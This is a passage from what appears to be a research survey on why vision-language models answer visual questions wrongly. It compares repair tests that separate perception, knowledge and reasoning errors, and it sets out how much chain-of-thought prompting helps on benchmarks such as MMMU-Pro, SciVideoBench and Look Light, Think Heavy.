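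*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested categories, including traditional instruments, dishes and festivals, instead of individual things. GPT-5.2 answered 67.7% of the factual questions correctly when the question named the category and 40.2% when a picture replaced the name. It recognised only 44.6% of the categories from pictures, so failed recognition probably explains most of that gap. The team then edited open models to recognise categories the models had missed. The edited models usually gave the right name but often still couldn't answer factual questions about the picture. If conventions behave the same way, teaching a model to label a clef may not connect the label to the rules the model has stored.

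Calderon and colleagues designed their method to work on other collections of text, so researchers could use it to test conventions. They could cut off a harmony textbook just before it gives the bottom line of the bass clef, ask the model about that line in several ways, and then show it a staff and have it name both the clef and the note. If the model gave the rule correctly and named the right clef but the wrong note, the cause would be either the two-hop problem or an error in reading the note's position. Showing a note on the same line, with the clef named in the question, would help to tell which.

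## Tests that repair one stage at a time

A repair test gives a model one thing it may have been missing and checks whether its error disappears. Suppose a model wrongly answers "perfect fourth" to the interval question. If it answers correctly once the prompt says where the two notes sit on the staff, it probably misread the notes' positions. Nobody has to interpret the model's written steps, so the test avoids most of the problems with error labels.

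The result depends on what information goes into the prompt. "The notes are on the bottom line and in the third space" repairs only the seeing stage, because the model still has to apply the clef. "The notes are E and C" gives the model the result of applying the clef, so it would also correct a model that saw the staff perfectly but didn't know what a treble clef means.

Researchers use five main designs. They usually check whether a model needed the image at all by removing it, though this doesn't repair anything.

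| Test | Held fixed | What a changed or unchanged answer shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | Question and options | If the answer is still correct, the model didn't need the image | A picture can change an answer even if the model doesn't use what it sees |
| Replace the image with a description | Question and model | If the error vanishes, the model can reason to the answer from accurate content | The description may do part of the reasoning, state the answer, or omit what words can't capture |
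| Name the depicted thing | Image, question and model | If the error vanishes, the model had the fact and needed the name to reach it | A failure to recognise the thing looks like a failure of recall |
| Supply the fact or convention | Image, question and model | If the error vanishes, the model lacked the fact or failed to recall or use it | The fact may give away the answer |
| Supply the solution plan | Image, question and model | If the error vanishes, the model could carry out the steps but hadn't chosen them | The plan may contain a rule the model lacked, and it doesn't prevent slips in calculation |

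Vo and colleagues used naming and supplied facts in their attribution tree, and Chen and colleagues supplied facts in their chemistry test.

### Removing the image

MMMU-Pro used text-only models to discard questions that didn't need a picture. Removing the picture works well for that purpose, but less well as evidence that a model used it. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found this with 332 counting questions about edited images, such as a pig with an extra leg. When the researchers replaced the images with plain grey ones, 94.6% of the answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, changed. This makes the model appear to rely heavily on what it sees.

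They then had the model draw a box around every leg in each edited image and its original. Among the pairs where it drew different numbers of boxes, its answer to the counting question differed in only 10.9%. In the rest, it gave the same answer for both images even though it had detected some difference between them.

The picture affected the answer by cueing what the model had learned about pigs. The model gave the animal's or object's usual count for 75.9% of the edited items with the image and 16.6% without it. Removing the image also removed the cue, so the answers changed for a reason unrelated to counting legs.

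### Replacing the image with words

Ding and colleagues also replaced the images with text. With chain-of-thought, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.5% from the diagrams and 75.9% from written versions of the same 436 geometry problems from the MathVerse test. When it answered directly, it scored 54.1% from the diagrams and 49.5% from the text. Misread diagrams therefore explain few of this model's errors on these problems.

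The same test on the edited animals shows that a description can give away the answer. The text included the object's name, the edit and the count, which was the answer to the question. The model only had to copy the number, and its score rose from 4.2% with the images to 100%.

That result also exaggerates the role of perception, because it suggests that nearly every error comes from misreading. For 26.5% of the items, the model drew the correct number of boxes but still answered wrongly. It had apparently detected the legs but did not use them in its answer.

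Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, found similar errors in geometry. They built 926 problems, each presented as a diagram, as a complete written description and as a set of small questions about what the diagram shows. Sometimes a model answers all the small questions correctly and solves the written version, but fails on the diagram. They counted these errors as a separate category, which made up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improved at seeing and reasoning. They acknowledge that some of these errors may still come from subtler perceptual difficulties, such as finding the relevant lines in the drawing.

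A fair description of an image must leave the reasoning to the model being tested. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used ARC-style puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example images and applies it to a new one. A model described each image separately, so that no description could mention a pattern across images. Models did significantly better with the descriptions added than with the images alone. When a strong model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one solved the puzzles, the pair came close to the strong model's own score.

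Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to perception. But their prompts told the describing model to focus on features people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. In one ARC puzzle, a small block in the corner encodes how far to rotate a larger green object. Describing the puzzle as "a small block and a green object" already groups the coloured cells into the two things that matter. As with the rotating triangles, it is unclear whether that grouping is perception or the first step of reasoning.

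Text may also suit these models better than images. In *VisRes Bench* (2025), models reasoned well from symbolic text descriptions but scored near chance on most of the tasks when they had to work from images. If an error disappears when a model is given a description, the description could have corrected a misreading, or the model could reason better over words than over a picture it has read correctly.

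Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026), in *VRIQ*, point out this ambiguity in their own test. They wrote descriptions for 209 visual puzzles, and people checked the descriptions for accuracy and for hints about the rule or the answer. Adding the descriptions to the images raised accuracy but left some errors. In a separate run, models described each puzzle before solving it. Among the puzzles whose descriptions a judge model rated correct, the strongest models still got about 9% to 12% wrong. These errors are the best candidates for pure reasoning errors, although a description can be correct without showing how the model represents a detail internally.

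Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also left all puzzles about rotation and three-dimensional shapes out of the 209, because they couldn't describe them in words without losing information or revealing the transformation. *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that this problem affects a broad class of visual tasks. If so, description tests will be least informative for the images where perception matters most.

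### Supplying the plan

A solution plan lists the steps, and the model carries them out. For the interval question, the plan might be "name both notes, count the letter names, count the semitones, then combine the two counts". This would help a model that counted only semitones but not one that added 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 and got nine, although both are reasoning errors. The plan also includes the fact that interval names depend on both counts, so it could fix a knowledge error in a model that lacked that fact.

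*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) uses this design for questions that call for a set procedure. It distinguishes perceptual failures, where the model hasn't extracted the evidence needed for the decision, from process failures, where the model has the evidence but its answer doesn't follow from it. The repair is to state the procedure explicitly when the model answers. An older test, PuzzleVQA, gave models hints in stages, with the last ones revealing the puzzle's rule. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues note that this measures how much each hint helps but doesn't show whether the model had seen the puzzle correctly.

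For the counting questions, Ding and colleagues had the model draw a box around each thing to be counted, then put those boxes into the prompt before the question. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers then differed in 60.9% of the pairs where its boxes differed, up from 10.9%. At a higher image resolution, its accuracy on the edited images rose from 8.1% to 29.8%. The boxes came from the model itself, so it must have had enough information to answer those questions.

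The same step made the answers worse when the boxes were wrong. In another set of images, an editor had removed an object, and the model sometimes drew a box where the object used to be. In those cases, the model correctly denied that the object was there 46.7% of the time without its boxes in the prompt, and never with them.

### Swapping in a stronger model

*Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models for both repairs instead of handwritten descriptions and plans. In the perception repair, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna described the image without seeing the question, and the tested model answered with the help of the description. In the reasoning repair, the tested model described the image and the stronger models answered from its description. An error counted as repaired if help from either stronger model fixed it, but a reasoning repair counted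 only if that model could also answer correctly from the original image.

The table shows the results for the two exams that have featured most in this debate.

| Errors repaired (%) | MMMU, better description | MMMU, stronger reasoner | MMMU-Pro, better description | MMMU-Pro, stronger reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 41 | 64 | 46 | 45 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46 | 57 | 43 | 41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51 | 52 | 32 | 40 |
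| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 47 | 54 | 31 | 45 |

On MMMU, using a stronger reasoner repaired at least as many errors as using a better description for every model. On MMMU-Pro, there was no clear difference between the two repairs for the two Qwen models. Yang and colleagues used 200 questions per exam, so Qwen3-VL-4B made only about 110 errors on MMMU-Pro, and the percentage of them that each repair fixed has a margin of error of about nine points.

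The reasoning column also counts errors caused by missing knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8 reasons better than a model with 4 billion parameters, but it also has far more knowledge of art history and pharmacology. If the small model describes *Las Meninas* accurately and the large one states where it first hung, the test counts this as a repaired reasoning error. These exams require so many specialised facts that such cases could be a large part of the total.

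The measure does, however, help predict how much models gain from reinforcement learning. When Yang and colleagues trained models this way, accuracy tended to rise less on tests where better descriptions had repaired more of the errors. The training apparently did little for perception, so it helped less on tests limited by perception.

### Why the order of repairs matters

Even a clean repair test has a problem when an answer contains two faults. The model from the first section gets through seeing, knowing and reasoning with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, so its accuracy is 0.43. We can show the problem by repairing two of its stages, one after the other.

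- If knowledge comes first, accuracy rises by 0.29 to 0.72. Repairing seeing then adds 0.18.
- If seeing comes first, accuracy rises by 0.11 to 0.54. Repairing knowledge then adds 0.36.

Both orders end at 0.90, a gain of 0.47, but knowledge accounts for 62% of that gain in the first order and 77% in the second.

The difference comes from questions that the model misreads and lacks the knowledge for, but would otherwise reason through correctly. They make up 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 7%, of all questions. The first repair leaves them wrong and the second corrects them, so the second repair's measured gain includes all of them.

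One answer is to average each stage's gain over every possible order of repair, of which there are six for three stages. This average is called the stage's Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for dividing the proceeds of cooperation.

| Gain in accuracy (points) | Seeing | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired first | 10.8 | 28.8 | 4.8 |
| Repaired last | 20.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
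| Average over all six orders | 15.3 | 34.3 | 7.3 |

Unlike the rows above them, the averages add up to the 56.8 points that separate this model from a perfect score. By this measure, knowledge accounts for about 60% of the shortfall. The averages take more runs because they require accuracy under every combination of repairs, eight in all for three stages. They also split the blame for a two-fault error without showing what would fix it. A developer who can improve only one stage should look at the first row, which shows the bottleneck as defined here and doesn't depend on the order of repairs.

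Error labels have the same problem, and some studies settle it by rule. Wang and colleagues assign each error to the earliest step that failed. The first of their four steps is perceiving the example images, so an answer with faults in both perception and reasoning would count among the roughly 80% of failures they traced to perception. *Seeing with You* (2026) uses a model to label errors and instructs it to choose perception if a misreading caused the later mistakes, even if the reasoning also failed.

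The repairs by Yang and colleagues show a different kind of overlap. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, better descriptions fixed 43% of the errors and stronger reasoners fixed 41%, but only about 60% were fixed by at least one of the two. Nearly a quarter of the errors could therefore be fixed by either repair alone. Averaged over the study's 17 tests, this was true of 39% to 44% of each model's repairable errors.

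In the product model this can't happen. If the model only misread the image, a stronger reasoner working from the faulty description should still fail, and if it only reasoned badly, a better description shouldn't help. So either the repairs affect more than the stage they target, or some of the errors were close to random. A strong reasoner can sometimes correct a misread value, for instance because a triangle's angles must add up to 180 degrees. The perception repair also gave the model up to four new attempts at each question, and in the chemistry test retrying alone corrected some of GPT-5.4's errors.

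When either repair alone would fix an error, the order effect reverses, because the repair applied first gets the credit. Finding out which effect is larger requires runs that combine the repairs, and a plain retry for comparison.

### Comparing four versions of the same question

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined several of these designs in *Sci-MMR*. They wrote 235 questions about figures in scientific papers, covering an average of nine panels each, and gave eight models four versions of each question. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 92% of a sample.

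| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Captions only, no figures | 38.7 |
| Figures | 46.1 |
| Figures and a tool for cropping and enlarging | 50.6 |
| Figures and written statements of the evidence | 73.5 |

Experts wrote the evidence statements, which covered only what a reader can observe directly in the figures. The statements helped most on the hardest questions, where average accuracy rose from 10.6% to 54.8%. Accuracy was almost as high with the captions alone as with the figures, and one model, Intern-S2, scored 9.8 points higher without the figures than with them.

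Li and colleagues then sorted the 1,014 wrong answers from the plain figure version by comparing them with the same model's answers to the other versions. They also counted how many of the required pieces of evidence and intermediate conclusions each answer stated. Slightly simplified, the rules run in this order:

1. If the original answer already states at least 80% of the evidence, the fault came later. It is an interpretation error if the answer states few of the intermediate conclusions, and a final-answer error if it states most of them.
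2. If the model is still wrong with the evidence statements and with the cropping tool, its answer to the evidence version decides. If that answer repeats less than 80% of the evidence, the model underused what it was given. Otherwise the error counts as interpretation or final answer.
3. If the evidence statements fix the error but the cropping tool doesn't, the crops decide. If they missed any of the regions that experts had marked, the error is one of access and localisation. If they covered every region but the answer states less than 80% of the evidence, it is an extraction error.
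4. If both versions fix the error, it counts as access and localisation when at least one crop matched a marked region. The remaining cases go into a category for everything else.

| Category | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Access and localisation | 40.1 |
| Underused evidence | 14.0 |
| Visual extraction | 3.1 |
| **Evidence-related, total** | **57.2** |
| Interpretation | 27.5 |
| Final answer | 4.2 |
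| **Reasoning-related, total** | **31.8** |
| Other | 11.0 |

The total for evidence-related errors depends heavily on whether underuse counts as an evidence error or a reasoning error. In underuse cases, the model had the evidence in writing and still got the answer wrong, so they are hard to classify as failures to find or read evidence. If they count as reasoning errors instead, evidence-related errors fall to 43.2% and reasoning errors rise to 45.8%.

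The access category is broad for another reason. Only 12.7% of the runs with crops covered every marked region, so an error that the evidence statements fixed but the tool didn't would nearly always be labeled an access error. But the model had the complete figures and could have read a panel without cropping it. The crops also had to match the marked regions closely, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a looser crop can contain useful information. Changing how close the match had to be, in either direction, changed few labels, and access stayed the largest category.

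The evidence statements replace the model's own reading of the figure, but they also identify which observations matter, which is much of the work in a question about nine panels. An error they fix could be a misread curve, an overlooked panel or a poor choice of what to compare.

Chance can also affect the sorting, because it compares single answers. With the cropping tool, models corrected 260 of their 1,014 wrong answers but changed 175 of their 866 right answers to wrong ones. With the evidence statements, they corrected 597 wrong answers and lost 82 right ones. The gain from the statements is too large to be noise, but any one error may be mislabeled by chance, especially where its label depends on the cropping run.

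The rules have no category for missing knowledge. A physicist may need to know what a dip in a curve means as well as see it, and the evidence statements describe only the dip. A model that doesn't know what the dip means will repeat the evidence but draw the wrong conclusion, and the rules will count this as an interpretation error.

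## How much chain-of-thought helps in each discipline

Unlike a repair test, chain-of-thought gives a model no outside information, so any gain in accuracy has to come from the same image and stored knowledge. Chain-of-thought raises accuracy by more than 14 points in some disciplines and by close to zero in others, and it makes some models less accurate.

### Two models on MMMU-Pro

In 2024, Yue and colleagues published the gains from chain-of-thought by discipline for GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B. They used the version of MMMU-Pro that puts the whole question inside the image. The direct prompt asked for the option letter, while the chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to think step by step and give the letter on the last line.

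| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, CoT | Gain (points) | LLaVA, direct | LLaVA, CoT | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 42.79 | 57.45 | 14.66 | 24.50 | 29.26 | 4.76 |
| Tech and Engineering | 23.23 | 37.72 | 14.49 | 20.65 | 22.98 | 2.33 |
| Science | 38.46 | 46.67 | 8.22 | 22.61 | 23.89 | 1.28 |
| Health and Medicine | 44.34 | 49.68 | 5.34 | 20.78 | 19.22 | −1.56 |
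| Humanities and Social Science | 57.87 | 60.08 | 2.21 | 36.60 | 32.14 | −4.46 |
| Art and Design | 61.55 | 63.14 | 1.58 | 37.53 | 20.42 | −17.12 |

(A few gains differ by 0.01 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's scores in all six disciplines, by 8.6 points on average, weighting each discipline by its number of subjects. By the same measure, LLaVA lost 1.6 points. Art and Design accounts for that loss, since LLaVA gained 0.8 points across the other five.

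Several of these gains amount to only a few questions. Art and Design has four subjects with at most 60 questions each, so GPT-4o's gain of 1.58 points is about four questions. For three open models on a video exam described below, chain-of-thought switched about a quarter of the answers between right and wrong. If it switched as large a share here, each change has a margin of error of about five to six points. GPT-4o's gains in Business, Engineering and Science are clearly larger than that, and so is LLaVA's loss in Art and Design. The other changes could be due to chance.

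The order of the disciplines is the same for both models, so it is more reliable than most of the individual gains. Two random orderings of six disciplines would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. But both models answered the same questions, so the match could reflect the particular questions in this exam as well as the disciplines.

### Errors removed

GPT-4o gained least in the two disciplines where its direct answers were best. That might be a ceiling effect, since a model that already gets 62% right has fewer errors left to fix than one that gets 23% right. The share of errors removed allows for this:

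errors removed = gain ÷ (100 − direct accuracy)

GPT-4o got 57.21% of Business questions wrong when it answered directly, and chain-of-thought lowered that by 14.66 points, a 26% reduction in errors. The reduction was 19% in Engineering, 13% in Science, 10% in Health and Medicine, 5% in Humanities and 4% in Art and Design. High starting scores don't explain this pattern. If they did, the reductions would be roughly equal, but the largest is about six times the smallest. GPT-4o also gained almost three times as many points in Business as in Health and Medicine, although its direct scores in the two were only 1.6 points apart.

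Another advantage of the measure is that blind guessing doesn't affect it. Lucky guesses correct the same fraction of the errors with and without chain-of-thought, so that fraction cancels out. Gains in points do depend on guessing, so the same improvement in what a model can solve without guessing produces a gain a fifth larger with ten options than with four.

Lucky guesses make up a larger share of low scores. Random choice scores 12.4% on this version of the exam. If GPT-4o guessed blindly whenever it couldn't solve a question, it solved about 12% of the engineering questions when answering directly and 29% when writing out its steps. On that assumption, the 14.49-point gain in its score means it solved more than twice as many questions.

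### Gains by type of task

*Look Light, Think Heavy* measured gains for tasks instead of disciplines. It tested 14 models that their developers had not trained as reasoning models, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1, on 12 tasks, most of them with 200 questions. For six tasks, the paper reports the average change:

| Task | What the model has to do | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
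| Mathematics | Solve problems about a figure | +6.1 |
| Several images | Compare images or combine what they show | +4.9 |
| Science | Answer 200 questions sampled from MMMU | +2.9 |
| Knowledge | Use common or world knowledge about a photograph | −3.3 |
| Visual grounding | Give the coordinates of a box around a described object | −4.6 |
| Counting | Count the objects in a computer-generated scene | −4.8 |

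Chain-of-thought improved performance in mathematics, science and multi-image tasks for nearly every model. It tended to help larger models and hurt smaller ones on logic puzzles and on algorithm puzzles, such as working out how many minutes rot takes to spread through a grid of kiwis.

In one of the paper's counting examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote a numbered list of the objects in a scene and stopped at seven, though there were nine.

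The "science" category is broader than its name suggests. Its questions come from an exam that also covers accounting and art history, and the paper's example asks for the probability that a baseball hit was Babe Ruth's. The "knowledge" category is narrower, and its questions have little to do with specialised conventions. One shows a tennis scene and asks which of four famous sportsmen is associated with the sport. The 3.3-point loss on these questions is therefore weak evidence about medicine or music theory.

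Venhoff and colleagues found the opposite for knowledge. Chain-of-thought helped most of the models they asked for facts about pictured subjects. But their prompt had the model name the subject first, and their questions were open-ended, whereas *Look Light, Think Heavy* used multiple-choice knowledge questions and only asked for a reasoning process before the answer. A single figure for how much chain-of-thought helps with knowledge would therefore be misleading.

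Gains in mathematics also vary widely between models. In the study by Ding and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 18.4 points on geometry problems with diagrams, three times the average in the table, although both figures are for MathVerse problems. It gained 26.4 points on the written versions of the same problems.

With only 200 questions per task, a single model's gain would have a margin of error of about seven points if a quarter of its answers changed. Averaging over 14 models reduces that error a lot, but it can't remove the effect of an unrepresentative sample because every model answered the same questions.

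*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,469 questions to test 14 skills that a robot needs, such as pointing at the handle of a tool, predicting which way a drawer will move and choosing the next step of a household task. Across 20 models, most gains from chain-of-thought were negligible or under 10%, and some models got worse. Giving the models more computing time to answer helped about as little.

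GPT-5, the best model, scored 52% and human volunteers scored 89%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Most of the skills are closer to grounding and counting than to accounting, so the result agrees with the lower half of the table and with the small benefit of extra reasoning on the visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Gains within a discipline

The disciplines in MMMU-Pro mix different kinds of question. Business includes both marketing and accounting, and in one of its questions the model has to calculate a company's closing balance from its opening balance, loss and payments to the owners. Another exam treats the kind of question separately from the discipline.

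Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SciVideoBench*, wrote 1,000 ten-option questions about 241 videos of laboratory experiments from a peer-reviewed journal. The videos cover biology, chemistry, medicine and physics and last about eight minutes on average. There are three types of question:

- Conceptual questions (370) ask about the principle or mechanism behind a step in the experiment.
- Hypothetical questions (385) ask what would happen if, for example, someone made a mistake.
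- Quantitative questions (245) require reading numbers from the video and calculating with them.

The questions are hard enough that graduate students in these fields scored 17.4% without reference material. The table gives the change in score when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The last row is the average for the 12 open models that Deng and colleagues tested with and without that request.

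| Gain (points) | Overall | Conceptual | Hypothetical | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.10 | 19.19 | 20.26 | 25.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.00 | 10.81 | 14.80 | 17.55 |
| GPT-4o | 10.10 | 7.57 | 4.68 | 22.45 |
| Open models, average | −1.87 | −5.36 | −3.68 | 6.26 |

Quantitative questions gained most in every row. Without chain-of-thought, GPT-4o scored 11.84% on them, the same as it scored without the video, and random guessing scores 10%. With chain-of-thought, it scored 34.29%. That removes 25% of its errors, compared with 11% for conceptual questions and 7% for hypothetical ones. The reduction on quantitative questions is nearly the same as in Business on MMMU-Pro.

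Ten of the 12 open models scored lower overall with chain-of-thought. On quantitative questions, 11 of them improved and the other stayed the same. Many had started at or below chance on those questions, so the strongest of them, InternVL-3-78B, reached only 21% even after gaining 11 points.

These differences between question types could produce differences between disciplines. If GPT-4o gained 22 points on quantitative questions and 8 on conceptual ones in every discipline, a discipline with 60% quantitative questions would gain about 16 points and one with 10% would gain about 9. The average gain for "Business" or "Science" therefore depends partly on how many of its questions require calculation.

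The results by discipline are less informative. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score by 12.85 points in physics, 10.26 in biology, 7.88 in chemistry and 4.67 in medicine. Medicine was also among the disciplines where chain-of-thought helped GPT-4o less on MMMU-Pro. But the 4.67-point gain is only 5 of 107 questions, so the ranking could easily change with another sample.

Deng and colleagues also give gains by discipline for the two Gemini models, including the largest of all, 27.74 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro in medicine. However, these gains compare results on different groups of questions. The percentages for Gemini's direct answers correspond to 107 medicine questions (29 correct), while those for its step-by-step answers correspond to only 31 (17 correct). The biology, chemistry and physics groups also differ in size between the two runs. The researchers apparently assigned questions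 to disciplines in two different ways. GPT-4o's results use the same groups in both runs, and the gains by question type aren't affected.

With chain-of-thought, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 14 points on the exam built by Deng and colleagues, compared with 12.5 on Video-Holmes, 6.6 on VideoMathQA, 3.0 on MMVU and 2.4 on MMR-V. Deng and colleagues take the larger gain as a sign that their exam requires more complex reasoning than the other four tests. That is plausible, but the gain also depends on the model, because most of the open models scored lower with chain-of-thought on the same exam.

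### Answers fixed and answers broken

The gain from chain-of-thought is the number of answers it corrects minus the number it spoils, so a gain near zero can hide many changed answers. Deng and colleagues counted both for three open models. In each cell, the first number is how many questions the model got right only when it reasoned step by step, and the second is how many it got right only when it answered directly.

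| Fixed / broken | Conceptual | Hypothetical | Quantitative | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3-78B | 42 / 61 | 44 / 58 | 34 / 7 | 120 / 126 |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 43 / 47 | 38 / 56 | 29 / 21 | 110 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 39 / 55 | 39 / 46 | 34 / 18 | 112 / 119 |

Chain-of-thought changed the outcome of 246 questions for InternVL-3-78B, although the model's score fell by only 0.6 points. On the quantitative questions, chain-of-thought corrected 34 answers and made 7 correct answers wrong.

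These counts also give a margin of error. If the steps fix b answers and break c out of n, and the gain is small, the margin is about

1.96 × √(b + c) ÷ n

For InternVL-3-78B, the margin of error is 1.96 × √246 ÷ 1,000, or 3.1 points, so small overall losses like those in the last column can't be distinguished from no effect. On the quantitative questions alone, the gain is 27 questions out of 245, or 11 points, with a margin of about 5 points.

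A model could score higher by choosing when to write out steps. InternVL-3-78B got 259 questions right both with and without steps. If it had chosen a method that worked whenever there was one, it would have scored 50.5%, compared with 38.5% for direct answers alone. That is an upper limit, because some of the answers that steps corrected were lucky guesses and nobody knows in advance which method will succeed. A simpler rule, using steps only for quantitative questions, would have raised the score from 38.5% to 41.2%.

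### What distorts a measured gain

Some of the measured differences have little to do with reasoning. A model that writes several paragraphs may fail to give the option letter in the required format, and the grader may then mark it wrong even if its reasoning led to the right option. Yue and colleagues suspect this happened with VILA-1.5-40B, an open model whose accuracy dropped considerably with chain-of-thought. Weak models that struggle to follow instructions are the most likely to be affected.

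Formatting alone is unlikely to explain LLaVA's 17-point loss in Art and Design, unless the model failed to give a readable letter mainly on art questions. Suppose that chain-of-thought changed none of its choices, and that its score fell from 37.53% to 20.42% only because replies without a readable letter were counted as wrong. Then 46% of its replies would have to lack a readable letter. If the share were the same in Science, the remaining replies there would have to be right 44% of the time, almost double LLaVA's direct accuracy in that discipline, to produce the score of 23.89%.

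The grounding task in *Look Light, Think Heavy* has a different formatting problem. Both prompts require an option letter, although the task has no options, and then box coordinates in the JSON data format. The chain-of-thought prompt also requires tags around the reasoning. In the paper's example, InternVL3-38B gave four named coordinates when it reasoned and an unnamed list when it answered directly. Part of the 4.6-point loss might come from formatting, depending on how the grader read these answers.

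A second problem is that a "direct" answer may not be direct, because reasoning models produce a chain of thought by default. Guo and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1-mini on the text questions of R-Bench with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, and it scored 64.0% both times. They suspect the prompt is redundant because the model already reasons by itself. The same prompt raised GPT-4o's score by 2.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 6.2. These questions had no images, but the problem also applies to questions that do. A gain of zero for a reasoning model doesn't mean that reasoning is useless to it, because both scores include the reasoning.

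Built-in reasoning probably affects some of the results above. Qi and colleagues' 20 models include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason by default, so a small gain from a chain-of-thought prompt would be unsurprising for them on any task. Deng and colleagues list a score of 64.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a chain-of-thought prompt, above the direct scores of older models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still reasons before it answers, so its lead comes partly from reasoning.

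The problem can also affect ordinary chat models, depending on the wording of the baseline prompt. A prompt that demands only the option letter, like the one for MMMU-Pro, prevents most models from writing steps. If the prompt merely leaves out "think step by step", a chat model may still explain its answer, which makes the measured gain from chain-of-thought smaller.

Comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from avoids part of the problem. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 24.7 points higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on algorithm puzzles and also did better on other reasoning tasks. Five open reasoning models improved only modestly on their base models across the 12 tasks. But this comparison includes the effect of the extra training as well as the longer reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the gain from CoT either.

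For current models, the closest equivalent is to compare one model's scores with its thinking mode on and off, though the result also depends on the prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 was prompted to write out its steps in both of its MMMU-Pro runs, so the small difference between them measures only what the thinking mode adds to written steps. The gain over answering directly may be much larger.

A third problem arises when a report keeps only the better of two scores. Yue and colleagues ran every model with both prompts and say that their main results use the higher score. This is fair to models that can't handle one of the prompts, but it hides every case where chain-of-thought lowered the score. Two models in the same column may also have answered under different prompts. Keeping the higher score also inflates results slightly. If the prompts were equally good and a quarter of the answers changed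 between them, chance alone would add about half a point on 1,730 questions.

The rule doesn't seem to have been applied to every model. The main results list LLaVA-OneVision-72B at 24.0% with the question inside the image. That is its score with a prompt that asks it to transcribe the question and think step by step, while its direct scores in the six disciplines average about 26%.

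## Why chain-of-thought helps some tasks and not others

On MMMU-Pro, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score by about 15 points in Business and by less than two in Art and Design. Chain-of-thought can change scores without improving reasoning, so these gains alone don't show that weak reasoning held the model back in Business and something else did in Art and Design. Writing out steps can help a model recall facts, or make it pay less attention to the image. Even when the steps do improve its reasoning, the size of the gain depends on how often the model misreads the image or lacks a fact.

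### Steps that carry out calculations

A model writes one token at a time and computes each token in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. If the answer is the first thing it writes, it has to finish the whole calculation in that pass. If it writes out the steps first, later passes can use the intermediate results.

An example in *Look Light, Think Heavy* shows four angles of x/6, x/4, x/3 and x/2 that together make a straight line. They add up to 15x/12, which must equal 180 degrees, so x is 144. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 144 when it wrote out the sum, but picked 168 when it answered directly.

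The best evidence that calculation accounts for most chain-of-thought gains comes from text-only models. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, making 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words, which a program could solve. It was 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else it was 0.7 points, from 56.1% without chain-of-thought to 56.8% with it.

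Published results may favour tasks where chain-of-thought works, but Sprague and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The last column shows the share of errors that chain-of-thought removed.

| Type of question | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 | 36 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 | 20 |
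| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 | 16 |
| Soft reasoning, such as murder mysteries | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 | 4 |

Chain-of-thought removed nearly as large a share of the errors on knowledge questions as on symbolic tasks, but much of that gain also came from calculation. The knowledge category includes MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad multiple-choice exams. Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions in both exams by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. On MMLU, those with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. The equals sign is a rough marker, because it depends partly on whether the model writes an equation, but it separates most calculations from the rest.

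Chain-of-thought also helped in subjects such as business, where many questions involve calculations. That probably explains much of GPT-4o's gain in Business on MMMU-Pro.

Sprague and colleagues then looked at which part of a calculation the steps improve. A model has to plan the calculation and then execute it. In one of their school maths problems, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that Courtney overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40. They had models write the plan as a short program, or as formal statements for logic problems, and then reach the answer in one of three ways:

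- The model gives the answer immediately after the plan.
- The model works through the plan step by step.
- A Python interpreter or a logic solver executes the plan.

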